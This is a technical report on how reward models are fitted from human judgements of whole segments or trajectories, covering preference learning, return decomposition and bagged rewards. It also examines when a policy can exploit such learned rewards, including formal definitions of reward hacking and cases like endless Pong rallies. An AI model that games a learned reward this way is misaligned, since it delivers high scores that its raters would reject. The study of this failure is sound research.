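# Per-step reward models learned from segment-level feedback, and whether a policy can exploit them

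## How is a reward for single steps learned from judgements of whole segments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The standard algorithms need a reward, which is a number, for every step the agent takes. For many tasks nobody knows how to specify these numbers, but people can watch a segment of behaviour and judge whether it was good, or which of two segments was better. Researchers therefore fit a model that gives each step its own reward, so that the total for each segment accounts for the judgements. The agent then trains on the model's rewards.

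The reward for each step is inferred from judgements of whole segments, and many different assignments of reward to steps fit the same judgements. An agent trained on one of these assignments may find behaviour that scores well under the learned reward but that the raters would have marked down if they had seen it. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation. What makes it possible depends a good deal on how the rewards are inferred, so this report explains the inference first.

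### Policies, trajectories and segments

Take a program that learns to drive a car through a town. At each step, say ten times a second, it receives a description of the situation (the state: position, speed, other traffic) and picks an action, such as braking or indicating. The policy is its rule for picking: a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. One complete drive, written out as states and actions in order, is a trajectory. If step $t$ earns the reward $r_t$, the return of the drive is the sum

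$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. The same policy produces different drives on different days, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, $J(\pi)$.

A segment is a contiguous stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the car crosses a junction. Its partial return is the sum of the per-step rewards inside it. The true reward $r$ expresses what people want, and the reward $\hat r$ is learned from their judgements. In real applications $r$ is unknown, but in benchmark experiments researchers know it, keep it from the agent, and use it afterwards to grade the result.

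Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that people can rate segments more easily than single steps or whole trajectories. Single steps are expensive to rate and hard to judge. The paper gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs, where it is hard to say what any one movement of the arm is worth. In driving, a rater would have to weigh safety, comfort and speed for every touch of the wheel. A single rating of a whole drive, on the other hand, blends its good and bad moments. A segment can hold one recognisable piece of behaviour, such as passing an intersection, reversing or parking.

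### The method of 2017

The usual starting point for this subject is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true reward. Earlier work on learning rewards from comparisons had typically compared whole trajectories and built rewards from hand-coded features, while the 2017 method used neural networks and short clips. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, still use its central formula to fit their comparison data, on segments of up to 50 steps.

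The procedure is a loop. The agent acts under its current policy, and the software cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories. Clips last 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot, and about 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in the Atari games. The policy starts as a randomly initialised network, and clips from this initial policy are used for a quarter of all the comparisons in the robot tasks and the first 500 in the games.

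A contractor watches clips of two segments and picks the better one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". The software discards the "can't tell" pairs and stores the others as triples $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the segments and the label $\mu$ puts weight 1 on the preferred segment, or ½ on each after a tie. Answers took three to five seconds on average. Contractors compared clips instead of scoring them because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

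Then comes the inference. A neural network $\hat r$ takes one step (an observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$) and returns one number. No label exists for that number. The labels bear only on whole clips, so the method assumes that the probability of preferring a clip depends on its summed reward:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)} .$$

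Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives a logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two sums. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how likely one player is to beat another from the gap between their ratings. Here the clips are the players, and a clip's rating is the sum of its step rewards.

The training algorithm adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy between predicted and actual choices. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the first clip of pair $i$ wins, and $y_i$ the weight that the rater's label puts on that clip (1, ½ or 0). Over all $N$ stored pairs, the loss is

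$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) \,\big] .$$

Suppose that clip 1 shows the car indicating, slowing down and giving way, and that $\hat r$ currently assigns those three steps 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. In clip 2 the car indicates, speeds up and cuts across the traffic, with rewards of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.4. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is $1/(1+e^{-(1.5-0.5)})$, or about 0.73. If the rater prefers clip 1, the pair adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the rater prefers clip 2, the pair adds about 1.31, and the next update moves the two sums closer together.

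That pull is equally strong on every step, because the derivative of the loss with respect to any step reward in the preferred clip is $-(1-\hat P)$, about −0.27 in the example. A single comparison therefore doesn't show which step led to the preference. The network learns a higher reward for giving way than for indicating only if it is also trained on other clips, in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

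The actual algorithm also allows for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that the answer is random, which turns 0.73 into $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05$, or about 0.71. The correction makes little difference for close pairs. For a pair whose sums differ by 10, the plain formula gives the weaker clip a probability of about 0.00005, so choosing that clip by mistake adds 10 to the loss, compared with 3 under the corrected formula.

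The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. The network $\hat r$ supplies a reward at every step, and a standard algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it. As the policy changes, so do its clips. Raters compare some of the new ones, and their judgements change the fit of $\hat r$. Acting, judging and fitting all run at the same time, so the reward changes while the agent is learning. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms because these cope well with a changing reward. A later system, *PEBBLE* (2021), deals with the same problem by relabelling the agent's stored experience, which improved performance significantly in its test on a four-legged walking robot.

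Christiano and colleagues estimated $\hat r$ with an ensemble of networks, three by default. They trained each network on its own random resample of the comparisons, normalised each network's output separately, and averaged the results. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of segments to send to raters. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent those on which the networks disagreed most about which segment the rater would prefer. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

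Normalisation sets the zero point of the reward, which comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine. Adding the same constant to every step changes both clips' sums by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The method therefore sets the mean reward to zero and the standard deviation to a chosen value, 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 in the games. The choice of zero point doesn't matter when all episodes last equally long, but if the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant rewards it for carrying on and a negative one rewards it for stopping. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of variable length, although they did so because the ending of an episode leaks information about the task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove more generally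 that when trajectories can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons of partial returns may not identify a reward with the right optimal policies.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task that had no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. Agents learned substantially in most games, but with human labels the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

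In the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels (choices made by a program that compared the true sums) did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that $\hat r$ made the task easier to learn by giving positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. If so, $\hat r$ differed from the true per-step reward even where the method worked best.

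### How long should a clip be?

In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues also tried segments of length one, so that each label compared two single frames. With the same 700 labels, performance differed greatly from that with clips, and they concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, so the researchers chose a length based on how long raters took to judge. With very short clips, raters spent most of their effort working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time per judgement grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

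*PEBBLE* also found that longer segments give a more meaningful signal than step-wise feedback, and suggests that the added context is the reason. Context surely matters to a human rater, but it cannot explain the gap in the 2017 robot experiment, where a program produced the labels by adding up true rewards, which requires no context. A more likely reason in that case is that each label on a clip constrains dozens of step rewards at once, while a label on a pair of frames constrains two.

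The shape of the logistic curve sets a limit in the other direction. Du and colleagues study an agent that gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each of the $m$ equal segments in an $H$-step episode. The probability of a thumbs-up is a logistic function of the segment's summed reward. When the sum is near zero, the curve is steep, and a slightly better action noticeably changes that probability. At a sum of 5, the curve is about 38 times less steep than at zero, and nearly every segment gets a thumbs-up, whatever the agent did at any one step.

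Their bound on the agent's total shortfall against the best policy contains the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. If $H r_{\max} = 20$, the factor is about 22,000 with one segment per episode and 2.7 with ten. They also prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponent, so no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence. If the agent instead observes the actual sum of rewards in each segment rather than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the best achievable shortfall does not depend on $m$, and cutting episodes more finely helps very little. The exponential factor therefore comes from reducing a long segment to one bit, not from the segment's length alone.

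The same flatness affects comparisons when the two sums are far apart. Du and colleagues' theory covers small, fully enumerated environments and an agent that keeps receiving labels, so it is more about how fast the agent learns than about exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis to larger environments and lets the algorithm choose how many cuts to make and where.

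### When can two rewards disagree about policies?

A learned reward will never equal the true one exactly. The useful question is whether the difference can mislead training, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal version. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

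$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi') .$$

The two rewards rank the two policies in opposite order. If no pair of policies is ranked this way, the rewards are unhackable, which means a policy change that raises expected return under one never lowers it under the other.

Their illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is incomplete but still unhackable with respect to the true reward, because no choice of rooms is strictly better than another under one reward and strictly worse under the other. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true values are 1 and 2. Small errors in the weights can also leave a reward unhackable or make it hackable.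 If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and the bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are truly worth 2.5.

One might hope that careful design makes most learned rewards unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove otherwise. Expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action:

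$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi$ counts the (discounted) visits. If the set of policies has some volume, meaning that one can nudge action probabilities a little in every direction, then two such linear functions either rise together in all directions or there is a nudge that raises one and lowers the other. So on any such set, two rewards are unhackable only if they order all policies identically, or if one of them is indifferent between all policies. Restricting attention to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not help, since those sets have volume too. Finite sets of policies are more forgiving and do allow interesting unhackable pairs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the main theorem by a different route and repairs the one about finite sets, which needs the extra condition that the policies' visit counts do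 not all lie on one line.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem shows only that such rewards are almost certainly hackable. Their definition of hackability counts a reversal of any size, even between policies that training would never visit. It is also symmetric, so a good policy that the learned reward undervalues makes the reward hackable just as a bad policy that it overvalues does. Skalse and colleagues concede most of this. They call the definition arguably too strict, suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some $\varepsilon$, and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

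Others have made the definition more useful by applying it to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which also notes how strict the definition is, applies it to only two: the policy that is optimal for the learned reward and a reference policy. This is closer to what a practitioner wants to know, because exploitation in training is an actual move from one policy to another that raises learned return and lowers true return. Hackability establishes only that such a move exists somewhere in the set of policies.

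### Three ways for a learned reward to go wrong

A reward fitted to segment labels can misrank policies for three distinct reasons, and the cure for one often does nothing for another.

Several rewards may fit the labels equally well. Suppose that in every labelled clip the car gives way exactly as often as it indicates. The true reward is 1 for giving way and 0 for indicating, and the learned reward is the reverse. Both give every clip the same sum, so they predict the same probabilities and have the same loss. Suppose one policy indicates once and gives way once, and another indicates five times and never gives way. Their true returns are 1 and 0, but their learned returns are 1 and 5. The learned reward ranks the policies in the wrong order, so the two rewards are a hackable pair.

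*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that such ambiguity can remain even in the limit of infinite data, because several reward functions can be compatible with the same data source. Under the paper's criterion, the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for that purpose, such as the same optimal policy. For example, potential-based shaping can greatly change the individual step rewards but leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states, $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ is the state after it.

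Raters may not be judging summed reward at all. The Bradley–Terry loss on segments assumes that nothing else affects their choices, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, describe this as the dominant assumption in the field. One line in the 2017 instructions to contractors fits this assumption: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Other lines fit it less well. The Atari instructions called a clip "definitely bad" if it might contain even one frame of the player dying, which is a rule about the worst moment rather than the total. For the one-legged robot, movement to the right had first priority and height only broke near-ties. A sum with a heavy weight on movement approximates that rule but doesn't match it exactly. People may also judge something else, such as how far a clip departs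 from the best available decisions, as Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022. If the model of the rater is wrong, the fit can settle on the wrong reward function no matter how many labels are collected.

Training on $\hat r$ changes what the agent does, so the network may also have to assign rewards to steps unlike those that raters saw. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all comparisons at the start. The resulting reward captured only part of the true one, and maximising it sometimes led to bizarre behaviour, such as endless rallies in Pong. To address this, they kept collecting comparisons as the policy trained. Many later experiments instead fit $\hat r$ once and then freeze it. Metz and colleagues, for instance, fit a reward model before training agents on it. They draw the 10,000 segments in each dataset from many stages of earlier agents' training so that the labels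 include poor behaviour as well as good.

The indicating car's failure required two of these errors together. The labels did not determine how to split credit between indicating and giving way, and the policy then moved to drives in which the car did one without the other. A rater who saw one clip from such a drive could have exposed the mistake. But if raters judge a clip by its worst moment, showing them new clips will not make their ratings equal the sum of the rewards for each step.

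## How is one score for many steps divided among them?

A comparison records only which of two segments a rater preferred. Other feedback assigns a number to a bag of steps, often the complete trajectory. Examples are a rater's mark for a whole drive, the final score of a game, and the measured property of a molecule that an agent has built one change at a time. Methods that turn such a number into step rewards are called return decomposition or reward redistribution. They differ mostly in how they assume the steps make up the score.

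An agent can also learn from the undivided score, since a policy-gradient algorithm can make every action in a high-scoring trajectory more likely. But *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) points out that this fails when exploration is hard, because the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with their length. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) tested the effect of late feedback on two simulated robots in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. They withheld the reward for $k-1$ steps and gave the agent the accumulated sum at step $k$. A standard algorithm did worse as the delay grew.

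A pair of two-step drives is enough to compare the methods. In the first, the car indicates ($x$) and then gives way ($y$), and the drive scores 1. In the second, it indicates and then drives on ($z$), and the score is 0. Suppose only giving way matters, so the true rewards are $x=0$, $y=1$ and $z=0$.

### Rewards that add up to the score

Efroni and colleagues assume that the score is the sum of the step rewards, each with some random noise. They work with environments small enough to list every combination of state and action. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the number of times that a combination occurs in trajectory $k$, and let $G_k$ be the trajectory's score. A candidate reward $r$ predicts the score $\langle d_k, r\rangle = \sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so finding the reward is a linear regression:

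$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_k \big(\langle d_k, r\rangle - G_k\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

The last term, with $\lambda > 0$, penalises large rewards and makes the solution unique. If the count vectors $d_k$ form the rows of a matrix $D$, and $G$ lists the scores, the solution is $(D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top G$.

The two drives give two equations, $x+y=1$ and $x+z=0$, for three unknowns. Every set of rewards of the form $(t,\ 1-t,\ -t)$ satisfies them. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the regression settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which has $t=1/3$:

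$$x = \tfrac13,\qquad y=\tfrac23,\qquad z=-\tfrac13 .$$

Both drives receive exactly their scores, although the truth has $t=0$. A third of the credit for giving way has gone to indicating, and driving on has a penalty to compensate. With a larger $\lambda$, the totals are wrong too. At $\lambda=1$ the rewards for indicating, giving way and driving on are 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125, so the drives receive 0.625 and 0.125.

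More drives of the same two kinds would not determine $t$, but a single score for a bag that combined $y$ with $z$ would, since $y+z=1-2t$. Similarly, the error bound that Efroni and colleagues prove is tight only for the combinations of rewards that the trajectories cover.

Outside knowledge can also determine $t$. Efroni and colleagues assume the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their regression does not enforce that range. If it did, the second drive's score of 0 would force $x$ and $z$ to be 0, so $y$ would be 1. This works only because the second drive has the lowest possible score. If it had scored 0.5, the range alone would have allowed any $x$ between 0 and 0.5.

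### An equal share for every step

Gangwani and colleagues do without a regression. They set the reward for a step to the average score of the past trajectories that contain it:

$$r_g(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{\tau \,\ni\, (s,a)} G(\tau),$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts those trajectories. The formula comes from a change to the agent's objective. Instead of the score of the agent's own trajectory, the agent maximises the average score of trajectories that share a step with it. Gangwani and colleagues describe the result as uniform redistribution, because every step in a trajectory gets the same credit for the score. They call this non-committal, a natural choice when nothing is known about which steps matter.

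Strictly, an equal share would be the score divided by the number of steps. Gangwani and colleagues drop that constant, because only the relative sizes of the rewards matter to them, and rescale the scores so that the worst so far counts as 0 and the best as 1. With the division put back, the example gives

$$x=\frac{(1+0)/2}{2}=0.25,\qquad y=\frac12=0.5,\qquad z=0 .$$

Driving on now has its true value, but the totals are wrong. The first drive receives 0.75 and the second 0.25, because $x$ occurs in both and its value is based on the average of their scores. The drives keep their order here, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If a two-step drive scored 0.6 and each of its steps also occurs in one other drive, which scored 0, it receives a total of 0.3. A drive that scored 0.5 receives 0.75 if each of its steps also occurs in one other drive that scored 1.

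Without the divisor, episode length also affects the total reward. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so a long, poor episode can have a higher total than a short, good one. For example, without discounting, 100 steps worth 0.2 each add up to 20, while ten steps worth 0.9 each add up to 9. The comparison methods have the same zero-point problem, and in both cases it disappears when all episodes have the same length.

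The averages change as the agent gathers experience. Gangwani and colleagues illustrate this on a 50 × 50 grid, where each episode lasts 150 steps and its score is minus the final distance to a goal. After 15,000 episodes, the rewards were sensible along the diagonal from the start to the goal. They were still imprecise in the two corners away from it, but this did no harm because the best route never goes there. In tasks with too many states for a table, the software labels each stored step with the rescaled score of the one trajectory that produced it, and relies on the agent's value network to do the averaging.

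### Predicting the score from a few random steps

*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) connects the two approaches. It starts from the least-squares loss, replaces the table of rewards with a neural network, and identifies two difficulties. Computing the loss for a single score requires running the network on every step of the trajectory, and the paper's robot tasks last up to 1,000 steps. There are also far fewer scores than steps, so some rewards fit the scores perfectly but give the agent little guidance.

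Their method draws a random set $I$ of $K$ steps from a trajectory of length $T$, adds up the rewards for those steps, and scales the sum up by $T/K$. The loss is

$$L_K(\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(G(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

With $K=T$ the sample contains every step, and the loss is ordinary least squares. The default in their experiments is $K=64$.

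With $K=1$, the network predicts the whole score from one step, as $T$ times that step's reward. If the network is flexible enough to fit each step's reward separately, $T\,\hat r(s,a)$ must equal the mean score of the trajectories that contain the step, because the mean minimizes squared error. Dividing by $T$ gives uniform redistribution, with the divisor that Gangwani and colleagues left out. The proof assumes that all trajectories have the same length.

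For values of $K$ in between, Ren and colleagues use the fact that the expected squared error of a noisy estimate equals the squared error of its average plus its variance. The average of the scaled-up sample is the full sum, so

$$L_K = L_{\text{least squares}} + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t}\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big]\cdot \frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big].$$

The variance is over the steps of one trajectory, so sampling adds a penalty on rewards that differ from step to step. The penalty's weight is 1 when $K=1$, about 0.015 when $K=64$ and $T=1{,}000$, and zero when $K=T$.

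In the driving example, a very slight penalty selects the exact fit whose rewards vary least within each drive: $x=0.25$, $y=0.75$ and $z=-0.25$. As the penalty grows to its full strength at $K=1$, $x$ stays at 0.25, $y$ falls to 0.5 and $z$ rises to 0, so the totals move from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25. Both this penalty and the smallest-norm rule give some credit to $x$, because the penalty favors even rewards and the smallest-norm rule favors small ones. Neither choice is based on evidence about whether indicating matters.

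Agents trained with the penalty outperformed those trained without it in most test environments. Ren and colleagues read this as a sign that the penalised rewards better approximate the true objective. Smooth rewards may equally be easier to learn from, which they also suggest when they mention more stable training. An agent's final performance doesn't show whether each step received the right reward.

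### Rewarding changes in the forecast

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, divide the score in a different way. They train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the final score at every point in the trajectory. Let $g_t$ be the prediction after step $t$. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

$$\hat r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_{-1}=0 .$$

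When these rewards are added up, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the total for the trajectory is the network's final prediction. This equals the score if the prediction is accurate. The training loss is the error in predicting the score, so the score does not need to be a sum of separate contributions. The score can depend on the whole sequence in any way the network can learn.

Suppose the car gives way in half of all drives. After it indicates, the best prediction is 0.5. Giving way raises that to 1 and driving on lowers it to 0, so $x=0.5$, $y=0.5$ and $z=-0.5$. If the policy improves and the car gives way nine times out of ten, the prediction after indicating is 0.9, and the three rewards become 0.9, 0.1 and −0.9. The reward for a step depends on the policy, whereas least squares fits one fixed value per step. The gap between the rewards for giving way and driving on stays at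 1. Repeating a step adds no reward unless the prediction rises again.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every episode has the same expected total in both. Such processes have the same optimal policies. Any division of the score that preserves the totals therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, even if it assigns credit badly to individual steps. The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent learns an optimal policy.

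The ideal division for fast learning makes the expected future reward zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this happens when the expected reward for each step equals the change in the Q-value from the previous step. The Q-value is the expected final score given the current state and action and the policy that follows. The immediate reward then measures how good an action is, up to an offset that depends only on the state. The agent can therefore compare giving way with driving on by averaging the immediate rewards for each, without estimating later rewards.

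In practice, the network has to learn these forecasts. Late states often contain traces of earlier events, and the network can predict the score from those traces without learning which action left them. The later state then gets the credit that the earlier action earned, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the explaining-away problem. Ren and colleagues add that predicting returns over long periods is a hard optimisation problem and that the method needs samples from the current policy.

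The next table puts the divisions of the driving example side by side.

| Method | $x$: indicate | $y$: give way | $z$: drive on | Total for $\{x,y\}$ | Total for $\{x,z\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, smallest norm | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Least squares, slight variance penalty | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform redistribution, divided by length | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
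| Change in forecast, giving way half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumed truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four methods rank giving way above driving on, which is the choice the scores give evidence about. All four also assign an undeserved positive reward to indicating. The two scores don't contradict that reward, because the car indicates once in every drive.

### One good item, or the sum of all items?

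Researchers in other parts of machine learning study the same problem under the name multiple-instance learning. Each label in their training data applies to a bag of items, and the task is to label the individual items. In the classical version, labels are 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), and a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. The bag's label is therefore the maximum of its items' labels rather than their sum.

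In the driving example, the classical rule identifies every step correctly from the same two labels that left $t$ undetermined under the sum rule. The second drive is negative, so neither $x$ nor $z$ can be positive. The first drive is positive, so one of its steps must be positive, and only $y$ is left. A negative label is very informative under this rule because it shows that every item in the bag is negative. A positive label is much less informative. If both drives had been positive, $x$ alone could explain them, or $y$ and $z$ together.

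The two rules also treat repetition differently. A bag with two positive items scores 1 under the classical rule and 2 under the sum rule. Some human judgements seem closer to the classical rule. In 2017, for example, Atari raters were told that a clip might be "definitely bad" because of a single frame in which the player dies, which is the classical rule with "bad" as the positive label.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, borrow the framework but keep the sum. Each trajectory is an ordered bag with a numerical score, and their change is to let the reward for a step depend on what came before it:

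$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

The hidden state $h$ is a running memory, and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it. The memory may represent a fact about the environment that the agent's state description omits, or something in the rater's mind, such as a mood worsened by earlier events. The loss is still the squared difference between the score and the sum of the predicted rewards, but training now fits $R$, $\delta$ and the starting memory together.

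Early and colleagues compare four networks. The simplest makes the usual assumption in reward modelling, that each step's reward depends on that step alone, and adds up the rewards to predict the score. The second is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, that predicts the score from its memory at the end of the trajectory. It produces no step rewards during training, so the researchers recover them afterwards by making a prediction from the memory at each step and taking the differences between consecutive predictions. The third, also an LSTM, outputs a reward at every step and sums these to predict the score. The fourth adds a direct connection from the current step to the output, so the memory needs to hold only information about the past.

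In each of the five test tasks, the reward depends on something hidden from the agent. Four tasks take place on a two-dimensional plane, last 100 steps, and show the agent only its position. Each has a treasure zone that gives a reward. In Timer, the reward depends on the time; in Moving, the zone moves from side to side; in Key, the zone gives a reward only after the agent has fetched a key; and in Charger, the reward is larger the longer the agent has charged up elsewhere. The fifth task adapts a lunar lander simulation so that the lander must take off again and hover after 50 steps on the landing pad. Programs computed the scores, so the true step rewards were available for checking.

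In the Key task, the network that ignores history had a mean squared error of 7.76 when it predicted the scores of new trajectories. It cannot do much better, because it must assign the same reward to the treasure zone whether or not the agent has the key. The three recurrent networks had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The second network, which predicts the score directly, had the lowest error, but it divided the scores among steps about as badly as the network that ignores history. Its step rewards had an error of 0.010, with a wide spread over ten repeats, compared with 0.011 for the network that ignores history. The step rewards of the third and fourth networks had errors of 0.002 and 0.001.

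Early and colleagues attribute this to the second network never computing step rewards during training. RUDDER also takes differences between consecutive outputs of a recurrent network, but it trains the network to predict the final score at every step, so the Key task result isn't direct evidence against it. The result does show that the accuracy of the totals is a poor guide to the accuracy of the step rewards, and with human raters, only the totals can be checked.

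On average over the five tasks, the fourth network was the best at predicting both scores and step rewards. It also tolerated wrong scores. The researchers swapped the scores of a growing share of the trajectories, up to half, and on every measure but one they had to swap at least 30% before this network did as badly as the memoryless one did with correct scores. The conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers knew in advance that two numbers were enough to describe the hidden information and gave the networks a memory of exactly that size. They leave tests with human scores to future work.

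A memory also makes the division less determined. Suppose the car indicates last, so the two bags are $(y,x)$ and $(z,x)$. Indicating after giving way can now have a different reward from indicating after driving on. Each drive can therefore split its score independently, which leaves two free numbers instead of the single $t$. An agent that trains on such rewards needs to observe the memory as well as the state, or identical situations will seem to have different rewards. Early and colleagues therefore add $h$ to what the agent observes.

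### Several bags in one episode

In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025) divide each trajectory into consecutive segments, called bags, and give each bag one score. Bags of one step give ordinary reinforcement learning, and one bag for the whole trajectory gives the setting of Efroni and colleagues. Shorter bags require more work from the rater but leave less uncertainty about how much each step contributed. In the experiments, dividing the score among steps was harder with longer bags.

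The Reward Bag Transformer network computes the reward for each step from all the steps in the same bag, including later ones. One loss penalises any gap between the sum of these rewards and the bag's score, and a second trains the network to predict the next state so that it learns how the environment behaves. The software cycles through fitting the network, relabelling stored experience with the new rewards, and training the policy.

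Tang and colleagues prove that if the step rewards in every bag add up to the bag's score, the divided rewards and the original scores have the same optimal policies. This is because a trajectory's total is the sum over its bags either way, so every policy has the same expected total. They observe that an equal split within each bag would also satisfy the theorem. The rule of Gangwani and colleagues is different because it averages over trajectories and so doesn't preserve the totals. As in *RUDDER*, the guarantee comes from preserving totals, so it gives no reason to prefer one such division over another.

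The condition must hold for every bag that any policy could produce, but the loss enforces it only on bags in the data. In the driving example, the smallest-norm fit satisfies the condition for both scored drives, but for the unscored bag $\{x,x\}$, in which the car indicates twice, it predicts ⅔ when the true value is 0.

There may also be no fixed step rewards that preserve all the totals. Tang and colleagues explicitly allow scores that are not sums. Suppose that a bag's score is the value of its best step, so $\{x,y\}$ and $\{y,y\}$ both score 1 and $\{x,x\}$ scores 0. For fixed rewards to add up to these scores, $\{y,y\}$ requires $y=0.5$ and $\{x,y\}$ then requires $x=0.5$, but $\{x,x\}$ requires $x=0$. Their network can avoid this contradiction by giving $y$ a smaller reward when another $y$ is in the bag. But the reward for a step then depends on what else happens in the bag, possibly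 later, whereas standard policy-training algorithms are designed for rewards that depend on the current state and action.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EBaReT*, preserve the bag totals exactly, whatever the data. Their system bids for online advertisements, where fewer than one bid in a hundred leads to a sale or other conversion. They do observe a reward for every step, but it is so sporadic that they pool it over bags of eight steps and hand it out again more smoothly:

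$$\hat r_t = \frac{e^{d_t/\beta}}{\sum_{j\in B} e^{d_j/\beta}}\; R(B).$$

Here $R(B)$ is the bag's total, and $d_t$ is the output of a classifier trained to recognise expert bids. The shares always add up to 1. With the paper's setting of $\beta=0.5$, a step whose $d$ is higher by 1 gets a share about 7.4 times as large. In the driving example, if $d$ were higher by 1 for giving way than for indicating, $y$ would get 0.88 and $x$ 0.12 in the first drive, and both steps would get zero in the second. The scores play no part in setting the shares, so the quality of the division depends on the classifier. Redistribution did not help the bidding system consistently, as a version without it did better in two of seven test periods.

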